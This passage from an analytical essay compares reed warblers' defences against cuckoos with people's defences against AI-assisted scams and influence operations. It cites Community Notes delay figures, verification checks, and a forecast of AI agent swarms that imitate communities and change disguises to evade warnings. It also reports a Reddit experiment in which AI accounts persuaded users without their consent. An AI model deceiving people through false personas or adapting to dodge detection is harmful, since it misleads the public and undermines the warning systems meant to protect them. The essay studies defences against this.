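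The moderators announced the experiment in April 2025, and Reddit banned the accounts. Neither step tested whether users became better at recognising AI accounts with other identities. A similar follow-up would be hard to justify. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes criticism that the users had not given informed consent, and reports that the university issued a warning to the principal investigator.

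### The forecast of AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of manipulation on a much larger scale. They expect that swarms, or groups of cooperating AI agents (AI systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision), will be able to imitate human communities and adapt as they do so. Swarms could make a few operators look like a large and varied public. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, discuss the risks for democracy and development in Africa.

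The 2025 paper is a forecast, and it says the eventual effect of swarms is not predetermined. Some parts of such swarms already exist. The service that Anthropic described used an AI system to coordinate many personas, and the Chinese operation that KIOS described wrote both sides of conversations. But none of the influence operations described above involved a group of AI agents that detected which disguises people recognised and replaced those disguises without human direction.

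A swarm that could detect growing suspicion could use that signal to time its changes of disguise as warnings spread. The operators in the reports mostly had to judge the timing themselves.

### How fast public warnings travel

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, records in unusual detail how fast people warn one another. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. This rule makes one-sided notes less likely to appear, but it also delays notes.

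*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) measured the delay for about 30,000 notes on health. The median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and voting added another 7.2 hours before the note received a verdict. However, 87.9% of notes never received a verdict because they attracted too few votes. For notes on all subjects, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 6.2 hours between the writing of a note and its first rating as helpful. The mean was 21.7 hours because some notes took far longer than others.

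Readers see many posts before their warnings arrive. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, cites a finding that only 13.5% of helpful notes were in place by a post's half-life, roughly when it has received half of its eventual attention.

X also displays few of the Community Notes that people write. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared when their ratings changed, so about 7% of all the notes appeared and stayed up. A low share is not necessarily a failure, since some notes are wrong or unnecessary, but many useful warnings probably never reach readers.

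The system also seems to be running short of people to rate the notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had broadly declined since May 2024. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that users submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore hardly changed (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03).

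These delays are long compared with how quickly an AI system can reword a post. In the health figures, a typical note that gets a verdict does so about 18 hours after the original post. An operator who posted a new version every hour would have published roughly 17 more by then. If each version needed its own note, the warnings could not keep up.

A note about the underlying claim could still apply to all of those versions. *Community Notes Across Platforms* tested a related idea on another network, Bluesky, where human annotators selected posts that made the same claim as a post with a note on X. Some of these posts appeared after X users had rated the note as helpful, so Bluesky could in principle have shown the warning immediately. Others appeared earlier, so the warning could only have been added later. The sample does not show how often each happens, but it shows that people can match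 a warning to a claim that has moved to another network.

Notes may also affect more than the posts they accompany. The review of the system's first four years reports that users who had seen notes wrote more reliable posts. It also reports that displayed notes increased anger in replies by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0%. More reliable posts could reduce the spread of false claims, but they do not show that users became better at recognising manipulation.

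Official scam alerts depend on similar steps. A victim or another witness must report the fraud, and an agency must check the report and publish a warning. The alert may be out of date by then if it describes only one message, but explaining how the fraud works could still help people recognise the next version.

### Checks that do not depend on appearance

People can also check details that an exploiter cannot change by rewriting a message. One invented journalist in the Iranian operation claimed to be an American freelance writer, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that X's account information linked the account to an app from West Asia, and Instagram's placed it in Iran. A reader could have found this clue without judging whether the articles looked false. Location information is not always conclusive, because people travel and some disguise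 their connection.

Checking where its articles came from exposed the false research institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the operators told ChatGPT to hide linguistic clues that they were Russian, but this could not hide the articles' origins. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. Some carried the names of people who had not written them.

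Journalists also contacted the supposed experts. One did not know that the institute was using her name until a reporter asked her about it, according to Fortune (2026). A person who gets an urgent message from a bank can make the same kind of check by calling the number printed on their bank card. The call uses a channel that the sender does not control, so it can expose an impostor however convincing the message is.

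A call-back check would have worked less well against the Social Research Center, because its local employees were real people who seem to have acted in good faith. A caller could have confirmed that the office and its researchers existed without learning who was behind the organisation, who paid for the work or why.

Content provenance has a similar limit. It attaches a signed digital record to a file so that readers can check who issued the file and whether anyone has altered it since. This could help expose a forged news report. But real outlets published the Iranian articles, so a valid signature would have shown only that the outlet issued the article, not that the journalist existed. Missing records are also weak evidence of deception as long as many honest publishers do not use them.

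Geng and Trotta tested Binoculars, a program meant to detect AI-written text. Its average scores for abstracts changed little after an AI system had revised them, which raises doubts about how well it detects writing that mixes human and AI work. For spotting manipulation, software that checks a message's claims or sender may help people more than software that estimates whether AI wrote it.

People already ask AI systems to help them identify scams. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT for this up to three times as often as others used it to commit scams. The company was assessing its own product, and its estimate does not compare the resulting good and harm. One scammer can send a message to thousands of people, while each potential victim may have to ask about it separately.

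The cases above show that such checks can expose a deception, but not how often people make them, how many deceptions the checks miss or how many honest senders they cast doubt on.

### Where the comparison with cuckoos holds and fails

The comparison works best for warnings about a single visible feature. Reed warblers that became warier of grey cuckoos did not become warier of rufous ones, and a person who looks only for em dashes may trust a scam without them. But a rufous female inherited her colour from a lineage perhaps a million years old, while the scammers changed their messages after hearing about a clue.

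Scammers can also learn from public warnings. Great reed warblers' alarm calls sometimes attract cuckoos, but a cuckoo cannot use them to choose a new colour. A scammer who reads that dashes look suspicious can remove them the same day. Publishing such a specific clue may therefore help careful scammers as well as their targets. Advice to confirm a payment by telephone remains useful even if scammers read it.

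Honest people can unintentionally make a clue less reliable. Kosch and colleagues cite evidence that words typical of AI systems became more common in academics' speech on podcasts after the release of ChatGPT. Suppose a word appears in 20% of AI-written messages and 1% of human ones. Finding it then makes the odds that a message is AI-written 20 times higher. If people start using the word in 10% of their messages, finding it only doubles the odds. Cuckoos don't benefit in this way, because sparrowhawks do not come to look more like cuckoos when warblers learn to tell the two apart.

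Besides learning to recognise a disguise, human defenders at an AI company can close an exploiter's accounts and examine the exploiter's instructions as well as the finished message. However, OpenAI's *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025) reports that some of the operation's X accounts stayed active after OpenAI banned the operation's ChatGPT accounts. The news site Philstar.com independently found part of the network. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes another operation, which returned after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024, this time also using AI tools from other companies.

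The rare-morph advantage, the most important part of the comparison, has not been tested in people. The threat reports describe exploiters who vary their identities and wording, but they do not compare the success of familiar and unfamiliar disguises. Researchers could test for the advantage by following several versions of the same scam before and after a public warning about one of them. If people respond as reed warblers do, the version in the warning should become less successful while the others work as well as before.
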